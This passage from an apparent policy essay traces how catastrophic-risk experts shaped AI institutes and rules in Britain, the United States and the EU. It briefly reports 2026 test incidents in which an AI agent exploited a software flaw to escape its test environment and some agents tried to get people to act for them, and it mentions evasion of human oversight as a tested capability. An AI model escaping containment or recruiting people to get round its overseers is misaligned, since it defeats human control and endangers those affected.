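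Ten governments copied the British model, which is strong evidence of uptake, but not all of the copies kept to its original purpose. The United States stayed out of the network's second and third rounds of joint testing, while Britain helped to lead both. Rachovitsa also reports that Washington and London proposed renaming the network and that the other members refused. The head of South Korea's institute responded to the tensions over the new British and American policies by saying that "we are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear". In late 2025 the members did drop "safety" from the name, and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

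### Labour promises a law

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. To the catastrophic-risk experts, this looked like an advance on Sunak, who had refused to rush into regulation. But when the King read out the new government's plans to Parliament two weeks later, he listed no AI bill and said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

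That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within the following year. He planned to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and the institute independent of ministers. The bill would have put the experts' two gains under Sunak into law, since both depended on goodwill.

Hassabis addressed the cabinet that autumn. He is hard to place on either side of the argument about the bill. He had signed the extinction statement, and as the head of Google DeepMind he knew more about frontier models than anyone else in the room, but his company was also one of the few that the bill would regulate.

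In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which ministers had asked Clifford to write. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, quickly endorsed it. Clifford's 50 recommendations were mostly about growth: more computing power, special zones for data centres, easier access to public data and wider use of AI in public services. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, the plan marked a notable shift in what the government expected of regulators. In their white paper, the Conservatives had expected them to use their enforcement powers to regulate AI, while Labour used the plan to encourage them to promote innovation.

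Clifford, who had helped to organise Bletchley and had been vice-chair of the taskforce's board, still recommended that the government go on supporting and expanding the Safety Institute, so the plan was not a victory for people who thought the catastrophic risks were imaginary. Testing the models and promoting the industry were compatible under Starmer, as they had been under Sunak, but a law that placed new duties on American companies was harder to fit into a plan for growth.

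### A new name

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on the most serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including fraud and images of child abuse.

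Rachovitsa compared the institute's public material from before and after the change. References to "societal resilience" had replaced those to "societal impacts", and the phrases "unequal outcomes", "harming individual welfare" and "public accountability" no longer appeared. She defines AI security as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious actors, and AI safety as covering the full range of intended and unintended risks to people and society. By her account, the institute now works only on security.

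The institute's later work does not support that last claim. The table compares its mandate before the renaming with what the institute and ministers have described since.

| | Before February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" | to help make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial" |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | central | central, with criminal misuse added |
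| Models that act on their own | one of the four areas of testing in April 2024 | still a subject of testing, along with alignment and loss of control |
| Effects on society | included bias and harm to individuals | bias dropped; work on persuasion and resilience continues |
| Legal power over companies | none | none |

The wording of the later purpose comes from the AI Security Institute's website, which also features a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people. Persuasion is a social risk that can do harm without anyone breaking into a system. Alignment does not fit Rachovitsa's definition of security either. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan listed strengthening "security and alignment" before release among the institute's purposes (Narayan, 2026).

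### Where the bill and the institute stand in late 2026

Kyle's year passed without a bill. By the middle of 2025 ministers were discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed it further. In November 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked about the government's intentions, and the minister replied that she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

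The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not mention an AI bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) describes the government spreading digital rules across many bills. One of these bills took the opposite approach to the manifesto. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains that it would let regulators temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could try out new AI products.

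Over the summer, in tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took actions that nobody had intended. One used an unknown software flaw to break out of a closed test environment, and some tried to get real people to do things for them. By September Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table.

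Even so, Narayan did not revive the bill. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The government refused to support it, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Two weeks later Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

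In October ministers chose to act through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and is meant to protect hospitals, power companies and other essential services from attack. Under the heading of that bill, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". On 19 October the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details to follow in secondary legislation.

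Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause much more broadly. She argues that it would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that refuse, because a developer could count as a critical supplier to, say, an energy company. She opposes the clause and has reason to stress its reach. If she is right, it would give ministers much of what Labour promised in 2024 without an AI bill. But the powers would depend on a model's use in essential services, whereas Labour's manifesto targeted the companies that build the most powerful models, whoever uses them.

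*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including that the government cannot require access to a model, there is no general duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a release. The MPs noted that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its safety assessment differs from the government's.

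The institute has fared better than the bill. It has more than 100 technical specialists, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Its weak point is still access, because the government has no legal right to test the models and has to negotiate with the companies. In Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the minister told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful unreleased models. Some of the talks took place at a gathering of AI developers that the King held at a Scottish country house, and some at the UN General Assembly in New York. They succeeded, and the institute was soon testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

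### Abandoned, or kept as security work?

Rachovitsa argues that the British government has turned away from AI safety and is helping to erase its vocabulary and expertise. The evidence is strongest on the harms that worried her most. The institute dropped bias, discrimination and accountability from its remit on a minister's instructions, and she is right that a government will find it easier to call a harm speculative once it stops studying it.

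However, those were never the main concerns of the catastrophic-risk experts, who wanted the state to be able to test for dangerous capabilities and for signs that people might lose control of a model. The institute did both before and after the renaming. Security had also been part of the effort from the start. The director of GCHQ served with Bengio on the first advisory board, and Hogarth had justified the taskforce by pointing to cyberattacks and biological weapons. The new name gave security more emphasis. It may also have protected the work, since a cabinet interested mainly in growth can cut a safety body more easily than a security one, although no minister has said that this was the purpose.

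The alliance has a drawback, which showed in how Narayan explained the summer's incidents to Parliament in September. He said that existing security measures and proper monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" them. He was treating an agent's escape from its test environment as a containment problem, which the operator can solve with better security. Many alignment researchers would first ask why the agent tried to get out. Narayan also warned of "a significant risk to public safety" if models improve faster than the methods for controlling and directing them, so the government still voices the experts' worry. But the measures he announced were nearly all for cyber defence and incident response, and he left the training of the models to the companies.

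## How far did they get inside the United States federal government?

The experts entered the British government at a prime minister's invitation, whereas in Washington some of their allies had held government jobs since early 2021. A foundation worried about catastrophic risks had also funded think tanks there since 2019. Their influence extended as far as a presidential order on the largest AI models and a senior post in the institute meant to test them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute still exists, but it has changed its name twice, and the White House has intervened in who runs it and what it publishes.

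### A foundation's money

The foundation was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which is close to the effective altruism movement and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico described the foundation's reach in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The table gives the main grants from that article, plus a later one to RAND from Open Philanthropy's page *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

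| Recipient | Grants | Role in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million for its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 | think tank on technology and security |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | nearly $3 million in 2022 | pays the salaries of technology fellows in government |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 | organised the extinction statement |
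| RAND | $5.5 million in April 2023, $10 million in May, $10.5 million in October | advised Congress and the White House on AI |

Some of Horizon's fellows worked for the senators who were drafting AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, relied on three colleagues for AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that matter for AI rules.

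Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that this was "a conflict of interest", because fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a stake. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's programme officers sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by the foundation would push for a licensing system that only the largest companies could cope with.

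Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, denied that the fellowship pursued any particular policy, screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or steered fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules on frontier models would cost the richest companies most, and called it "misguided" to suspect anyone of acting for money. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

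The suspicion about profit is the weaker part of the charge. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023. Moskovitz promised to give away any gains from his Anthropic shares, and in 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The suspicion about belief is stronger, since a foundation that pays for staff in a dozen offices can make its own worries more familiar there than other people's. Civil rights groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that September, but Raji thought they were badly outmatched in money and organisation. Supporters and critics of the network agreed that congressional offices took the fellows because Congress had very few staff who understood the technology.

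The network had reached the White House earlier. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, worked there from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites government records showing that Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, also from CSET, to help craft AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

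The news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. The first of those limits came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. They owed more to rivalry with China than to fear of losing control of AI, so they are at best a partial success for the catastrophic-risk experts. But they show that part of the American network had access, and probably influence, before the shock that was supposed to bring that influence, which fits Cross's account better than Haas's.

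### What Biden asked of the developers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defence, and told the Commerce Department to demand information from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are very large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), each company had to report:

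- its training plans, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do something harmful, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write the guidance for those tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. A temporary compute threshold determined which models the rules covered.

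Biden's presidential order clearly reflects the concerns of the catastrophic-risk experts, including their fear of losing control of AI. As examples of dangerous abilities, his officials listed helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

But companies only had to report. They didn't need a licence to train or release a model, and the model didn't have to pass any test. A company could send the government alarming results and release the model the next day without breaking this part of the order.

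### RAND's part in the order

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, RAND's senior information scientist, emailed several people a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. RAND told Politico that the plan was not yet final. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, and the Republican senator Mitt Romney said the testimony he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

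That December, Politico reported that RAND had also helped to write Biden's order. According to Best of AI's summary, Politico relied on an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about this (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, he said that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4, which contains the reporting duties. He added that all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony appeared in the order.

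RAND acknowledged helping with Biden's executive order. According to Cruz, Matheny openly admitted it days before Biden signed the order, and a spokesperson later said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), the spokesperson describes this kind of work as RAND's purpose. The Daily Beast had to correct its article's description of RAND's role in the drafting.

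Cruz is not a neutral source, because he wanted to show that the order was part of a campaign to censor Americans, though its reporting duties do not tell companies what their models may say. But he and RAND agree that RAND's proposals were used in drafting the order, which makes this the best-documented case in the United States of the government using such proposals.

It is harder to show that RAND changed the decision. Leading AI companies had already made voluntary safety and security promises to Biden in July 2023, so the White House would probably have asked them for test results in some form anyway. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order. RAND may already have sent in its drafts by then, in which case the six recommendations match because his testimony and the order both repeat the same advice. The order also left out licensing, the most demanding of the RAND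 experts' proposals. RAND's experts probably had more influence on what companies had to report than on whether they had to report.

### An institute inside a measurement agency

On 1 November, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute while its secretary, Gina Raimondo, was at Bletchley Park for Sunak's summit. Raimondo put the institute inside NIST, an agency of measurement scientists that writes standards and does not regulate AI companies, whereas Sunak had given Hogarth a new unit that reported to the prime minister.

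NIST's scientists and their allies in Congress had strict standards for evidence, and the newcomers met resistance within weeks. In December six leading members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, complained to NIST that it was planning grants for AI safety research without an open competition. They also wrote that outside groups in the field often "fail to provide evidence of their claims". The letter did not name the planned recipients, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that two unnamed people told Politico RAND was one. NIST replied that it was looking into a competitive process and had not decided anything.

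The next quarrel was over Christiano. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that NIST employees were threatening to resign if he joined the institute, because they thought his links to effective altruism and longtermism would damage its objectivity. One source said Raimondo's department had rushed his hiring. The story is weak evidence of a staff revolt, because it relies on "at least two" anonymous people and VentureBeat does not say that they worked at NIST. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists gave a more balanced view on the record. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work Biden had ordered on weapons, and said he understood why measurement scientists were uneasy about testing for "hypothetical risks".

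Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano in April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives his title as head of AI safety and his main task as testing frontier models for "capabilities of national security concern". He had experience with such testing because he had started the evaluation project that became METR. He was the only alignment researcher among the institute's seven leaders. The others included a NIST scientist, a Stanford political scientist and officials from elsewhere in government.

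In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and it later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the British institute. *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* explains that the agreements let the government's testers see new models and suggest improvements before release. In October, Biden followed his order with a national security memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which made the institute the companies' main contact in government for voluntary testing. By the end of the year the experts had a colleague in a senior post, agreements with two companies and a president's instructions, but Congress had put none of these into law.

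### The people leave first

The experts first lost their posts, then part of their mandate, and finally the office lost its independence. The losses began when Trump took office. He revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 with an order of his own, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Researchers at RAND had warned in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quotes, that a new president could overturn the order, and had suggested that Congress pass something more permanent.

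Trump's revocation removed the basis for the reporting duties but did not close the institute, because Commerce had set it up separately. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. According to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's other leading AI officials went to universities and think tanks, and some went to AI companies. The administration left the institute out of its delegation to the Paris summit that month.

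On 20 February Fortune (2025) reported that planned job cuts might put an end to the institute. Most of its staff were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that closing it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". The institute survived, and for its first four months under Trump it kept its name and formal tasks, but it lost its director and much of its standing.

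### What Commerce cut from the mandate, and what it kept

At the end of May, officials were planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before (Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025)). Five days later Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), without the word "safety". He complained that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security".

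The table compares two U.S. Department of Commerce announcements, Lutnick's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) and Raimondo's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

| | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | be industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
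| Testing | the most advanced models, for "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | unclassified tests for national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Examples of risks | none given | cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Standards | for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content | voluntary standards, and guidelines for security |
| Outside partners | universities, industry, civil society | developers, evaluators, defence and intelligence agencies |
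| Other countries | align its work with institutes in allied countries | oppose "burdensome" foreign rules and assess rivals' AI for backdoors |

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". But Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the change as a shift away from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public, and towards speed and competition.

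Each is right about a different part of the mandate. Commerce kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which had been Christiano's job under Biden, and the voluntary agreements that made them possible. Lutnick's phrase about a main point of contact also resembled one in Biden's memorandum. But Lutnick dropped civil society, the authentication of AI-generated content and the aim of working in step with allies. The phrase "demonstrable risks" could also exclude a future loss of control, the experts' deepest worry, since nobody can demonstrate it in advance. Biden's officials had named that danger in 2023. Lutnick's list of examples left it out, although the list was open-ended.

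The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, restored some of it. Trump's advisers asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, and to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. They also asked it to help the defence research agency DARPA with a programme on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and ways to control AI systems, both of which alignment researchers had worked on for years. But they told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks so, as in Britain, work on social harms lost more government support than work on catastrophic ones.

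### How the White House took charge in 2026

In April 2026 Trump's Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. At OpenAI he had studied how weaker supervisors can direct a more capable model, a central problem of alignment. As director, Burns would run the whole office, whereas Christiano had been one of its seven leaders under Biden.

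The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a bitter dispute (quoted in Slashdot, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder version from the Commerce side, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the entry formalities. Neither account mentions doubts about his competence.

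His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported. An official told ExecutiveGov that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI, which still had no permanent director in November.

The testing grew in these months. On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to work with CAISI, but the Commerce Department then deleted the details from its website, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026). Musk's companies had not signed up to help the institute under Biden. On 2 June Trump signed an order on voluntary review of new models, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed officials with its ability to find and exploit software flaws (NHPR's *Trump signs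 AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

But the public could see less of the results. A week after that order, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while national security agencies set up a classified process. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Trump had asked for that work in his Action Plan a year earlier.

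CAISI has still published some material since then, including guidance on how companies should prepare for incidents during training and testing. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives its user. Dangerous-capability evaluations for weapons are meant to measure uplift, so some of the experts' methods are still in official use. But such guidance covers how to test a model and does not report which models did badly.

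By the autumn the office had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump wants people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter's wording during a nationwide halt to flights. Catastrophic-risk experts use "superintelligence" for what they fear most, a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but Trump uses the word for all AI. The second renaming seems to have changed little besides the name, since the description on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page opens with Lutnick's text from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

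The change in who directs CAISSI matters more. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026, citing The Information). Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISSI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

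Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. Others think an office with $10 million a year would benefit from a supporter close to the president, and a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. The office was never legally independent, since a commerce secretary created it and could choose its director and tasks. This helped the experts under Biden, because Raimondo could appoint Christiano over the reported objections of NIST scientists, but it left them with no protection when a different White House objected to Burns.

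## How much of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI was their doing?

The European Union put its rules for the most capable AI models into a statute, so a new leader cannot cancel them with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's executive order. Experts on catastrophic risk had campaigned for such rules since 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and Bengio later helped to write the code of practice that most leading AI companies use to comply with them. But many politicians and campaign groups who were not especially worried about catastrophe also wanted to regulate these models, so the experts deserve less credit than their early start alone suggests.

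### The campaign before ChatGPT

The European Commission's draft AI Act, presented in April 2021, sorted AI systems by "intended purpose", a choice that Boine and Rolnick (2023) examine in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*. Software for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk and was subject to strict requirements. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write emails, stories and simple programs, had no single purpose. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk, should not be excluded*, the draft in effect exempted the developers of such models from several requirements. A company that built a high-risk product on such a model would have had to meet those requirements instead.

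Two groups of catastrophic-risk experts commented on the draft that August. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) welcomed the plan to regulate. Its six signatories included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on global risks who now holds a post under the Act. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, asked the Commission to take account of AI's "full (and future) risks", according to a reader's summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*. The Institute's example was a present harm, GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with violence.

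At first, governments moved the other way. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the EU (where national ministers negotiate laws), proposed an article saying that a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any duties. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the wording.

At a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, asked that developers of general-purpose systems meet the draft's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Stuart Russell told the hearing that many AI researchers found the exemption "puzzling", and that it made sense to check a system once, at the large company selling it, rather than at each of the smaller firms using it.

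Other speakers agreed for different reasons. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, compared general-purpose systems to chemicals, whose makers are responsible for them even if they don't know how buyers will use them. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, objected that officials had imagined one system with one kind of risk and one user. Tudorache, who was steering the Act through Parliament, wanted "as few exclusions as possible", according to the *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022).

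France, which by then held the Council presidency, proposed bringing general-purpose systems into the AI Act on 13 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. The table compares its text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), with the articles that the Future of Life Institute drafted the same month in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022).

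| | Future of Life Institute | French presidency |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | systems able to perform general functions | systems whose provider intends them to perform such functions |
| Who has duties | all providers of such systems | providers of systems that might have high-risk uses |
| Check before sale | an assessment involving an outside body | the provider's own internal check |
| Exemptions | none | small and medium-sized firms, and providers that rule out high-risk uses in good faith |

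The institute announced in its newsletter that "France backs major FLI position" (Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*). France had adopted the main idea, though without the outside check, but it is less clear that it did so because of the institute. Member states had already commented on the Slovenian article, and committees of the Parliament had proposed amendments. Axel Voss, a conservative German member, had suggested a version of the institute's recommendation in a draft opinion. The similar wording is not conclusive either. Both definitions list image and speech recognition, question answering and translation, but the Slovenians had written that list first, to exclude such systems.

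The institute's arguments also make its influence hard to separate from that of its allies. Its EU team said in an online question session, the Future of Life Institute's *AMA*, that one of its two priorities in Europe was to "mitigate the (existential) risk" of AI. In its May 2022 paper, however, it based its case on bias, safety and the burden on small European firms, and took much of that case from ALLAI. In June one of its researchers and a fellow of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties co-wrote *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022). By October ten civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, had joined its call for duties on developers, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). This was good coalition-building, but a lawmaker could support all these demands without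 believing that AI might escape human control.

Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can hardly have shaped a text that had taken more than a year to negotiate. The ministers agreed that some requirements for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose ones, but postponed the details. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the Commission would first assess the likely effects and then specify the duties in a later implementing act.

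Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) treats the delay as a victory for American technology companies, which had lobbied hard to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act, with late help from the US government. NEWS.am, retelling a Politico article, says Google and Microsoft lost their arguments with the institute, and reports that most people thought the institute was effective in Brussels. Each account is partly right, because the companies had failed to keep these systems out of the Act, but their obligations had not yet been specified.

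The experts had access in Brussels, and probably some influence, without a shock. They had an opening because the Commission had proposed a bill, and every government and committee had to take a position on it.

### Parliament writes duties for models

ChatGPT made it harder to postpone the details. In April 2023 researchers from the AI Now Institute, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute and the Mozilla Foundation published a brief asking the EU not to exempt the original developers of general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and organisations joined them, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. Gebru's institute had just dismissed the pause letter's warnings as hype, but it agreed with the letter's publishers that the developers should be regulated.

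Parliament adopted its position in June. Members wanted developers of "foundation models", large models that others build on, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers would also have to test their models, and if the models generate text or images, publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train them. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) shows these amendments alongside the Council's and the Commission's texts. Parliament's list of risks does not include loss of control, and it reads more like the work of rights groups than of alignment researchers.

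The Future of Life Institute changed its argument that summer. A year earlier it had talked about start-ups and biased chatbots. For the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, Brakel and Uuk (2023) opened the *FLI Position Paper* with recent warnings from "eminent pioneers" of AI about its dangers. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, alluded to the risk of extinction in her annual speech to Parliament, as CEPS (2024) recalls with disapproval. The shock had made it respectable in Brussels to cite catastrophe as a reason for regulating AI, though a majority in Parliament already supported the experts' main demand for other reasons.

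### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

European companies, not only AI developers, organised against the new duties. In an open letter, 150 of them warned that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty", according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The letter's initiators included the chair of Airbus, a venture capital investor and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, a new Paris company building large models. He also sat on the AI commission that the French government set up in September.

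In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said afterwards that Europe needed "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, to protect.

Spain, which now chaired the Council, had been making progress on a tiered scheme with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November the three governments turned against it. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal to pressure from domestic AI companies and warns that it could prevent the whole Act from passing.

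In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties (Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023)). Developers would publish technical data sheets describing their models, the results of studies on bias, and intended uses. A European body would draw up guidelines. The law would regulate AI systems and their uses rather than the underlying models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. This was close to the Commission's thinking in 2021, and would have undone most of what the experts and their allies had gained since.

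Supporters of binding rules responded with their own letters. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that if the EU dropped general-purpose AI models from the Act, people would remember it as a historic failure. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and negotiators reached a deal in December.

Each side got something. The negotiating text of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted models from most duties if their developers published the weights and other technical information under an open-source licence. Mistral, which had released its first model this way, stood to gain. The exemption did not cover models with systemic risk. Developers could also use a code of practice to show that they complied. This resembled the proposal in the three governments'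 paper, but the code would be backed by a law and fines. Spain told the other governments in a Council of the EU note that the model rules would need central oversight by a new AI Office with strong links to scientists.

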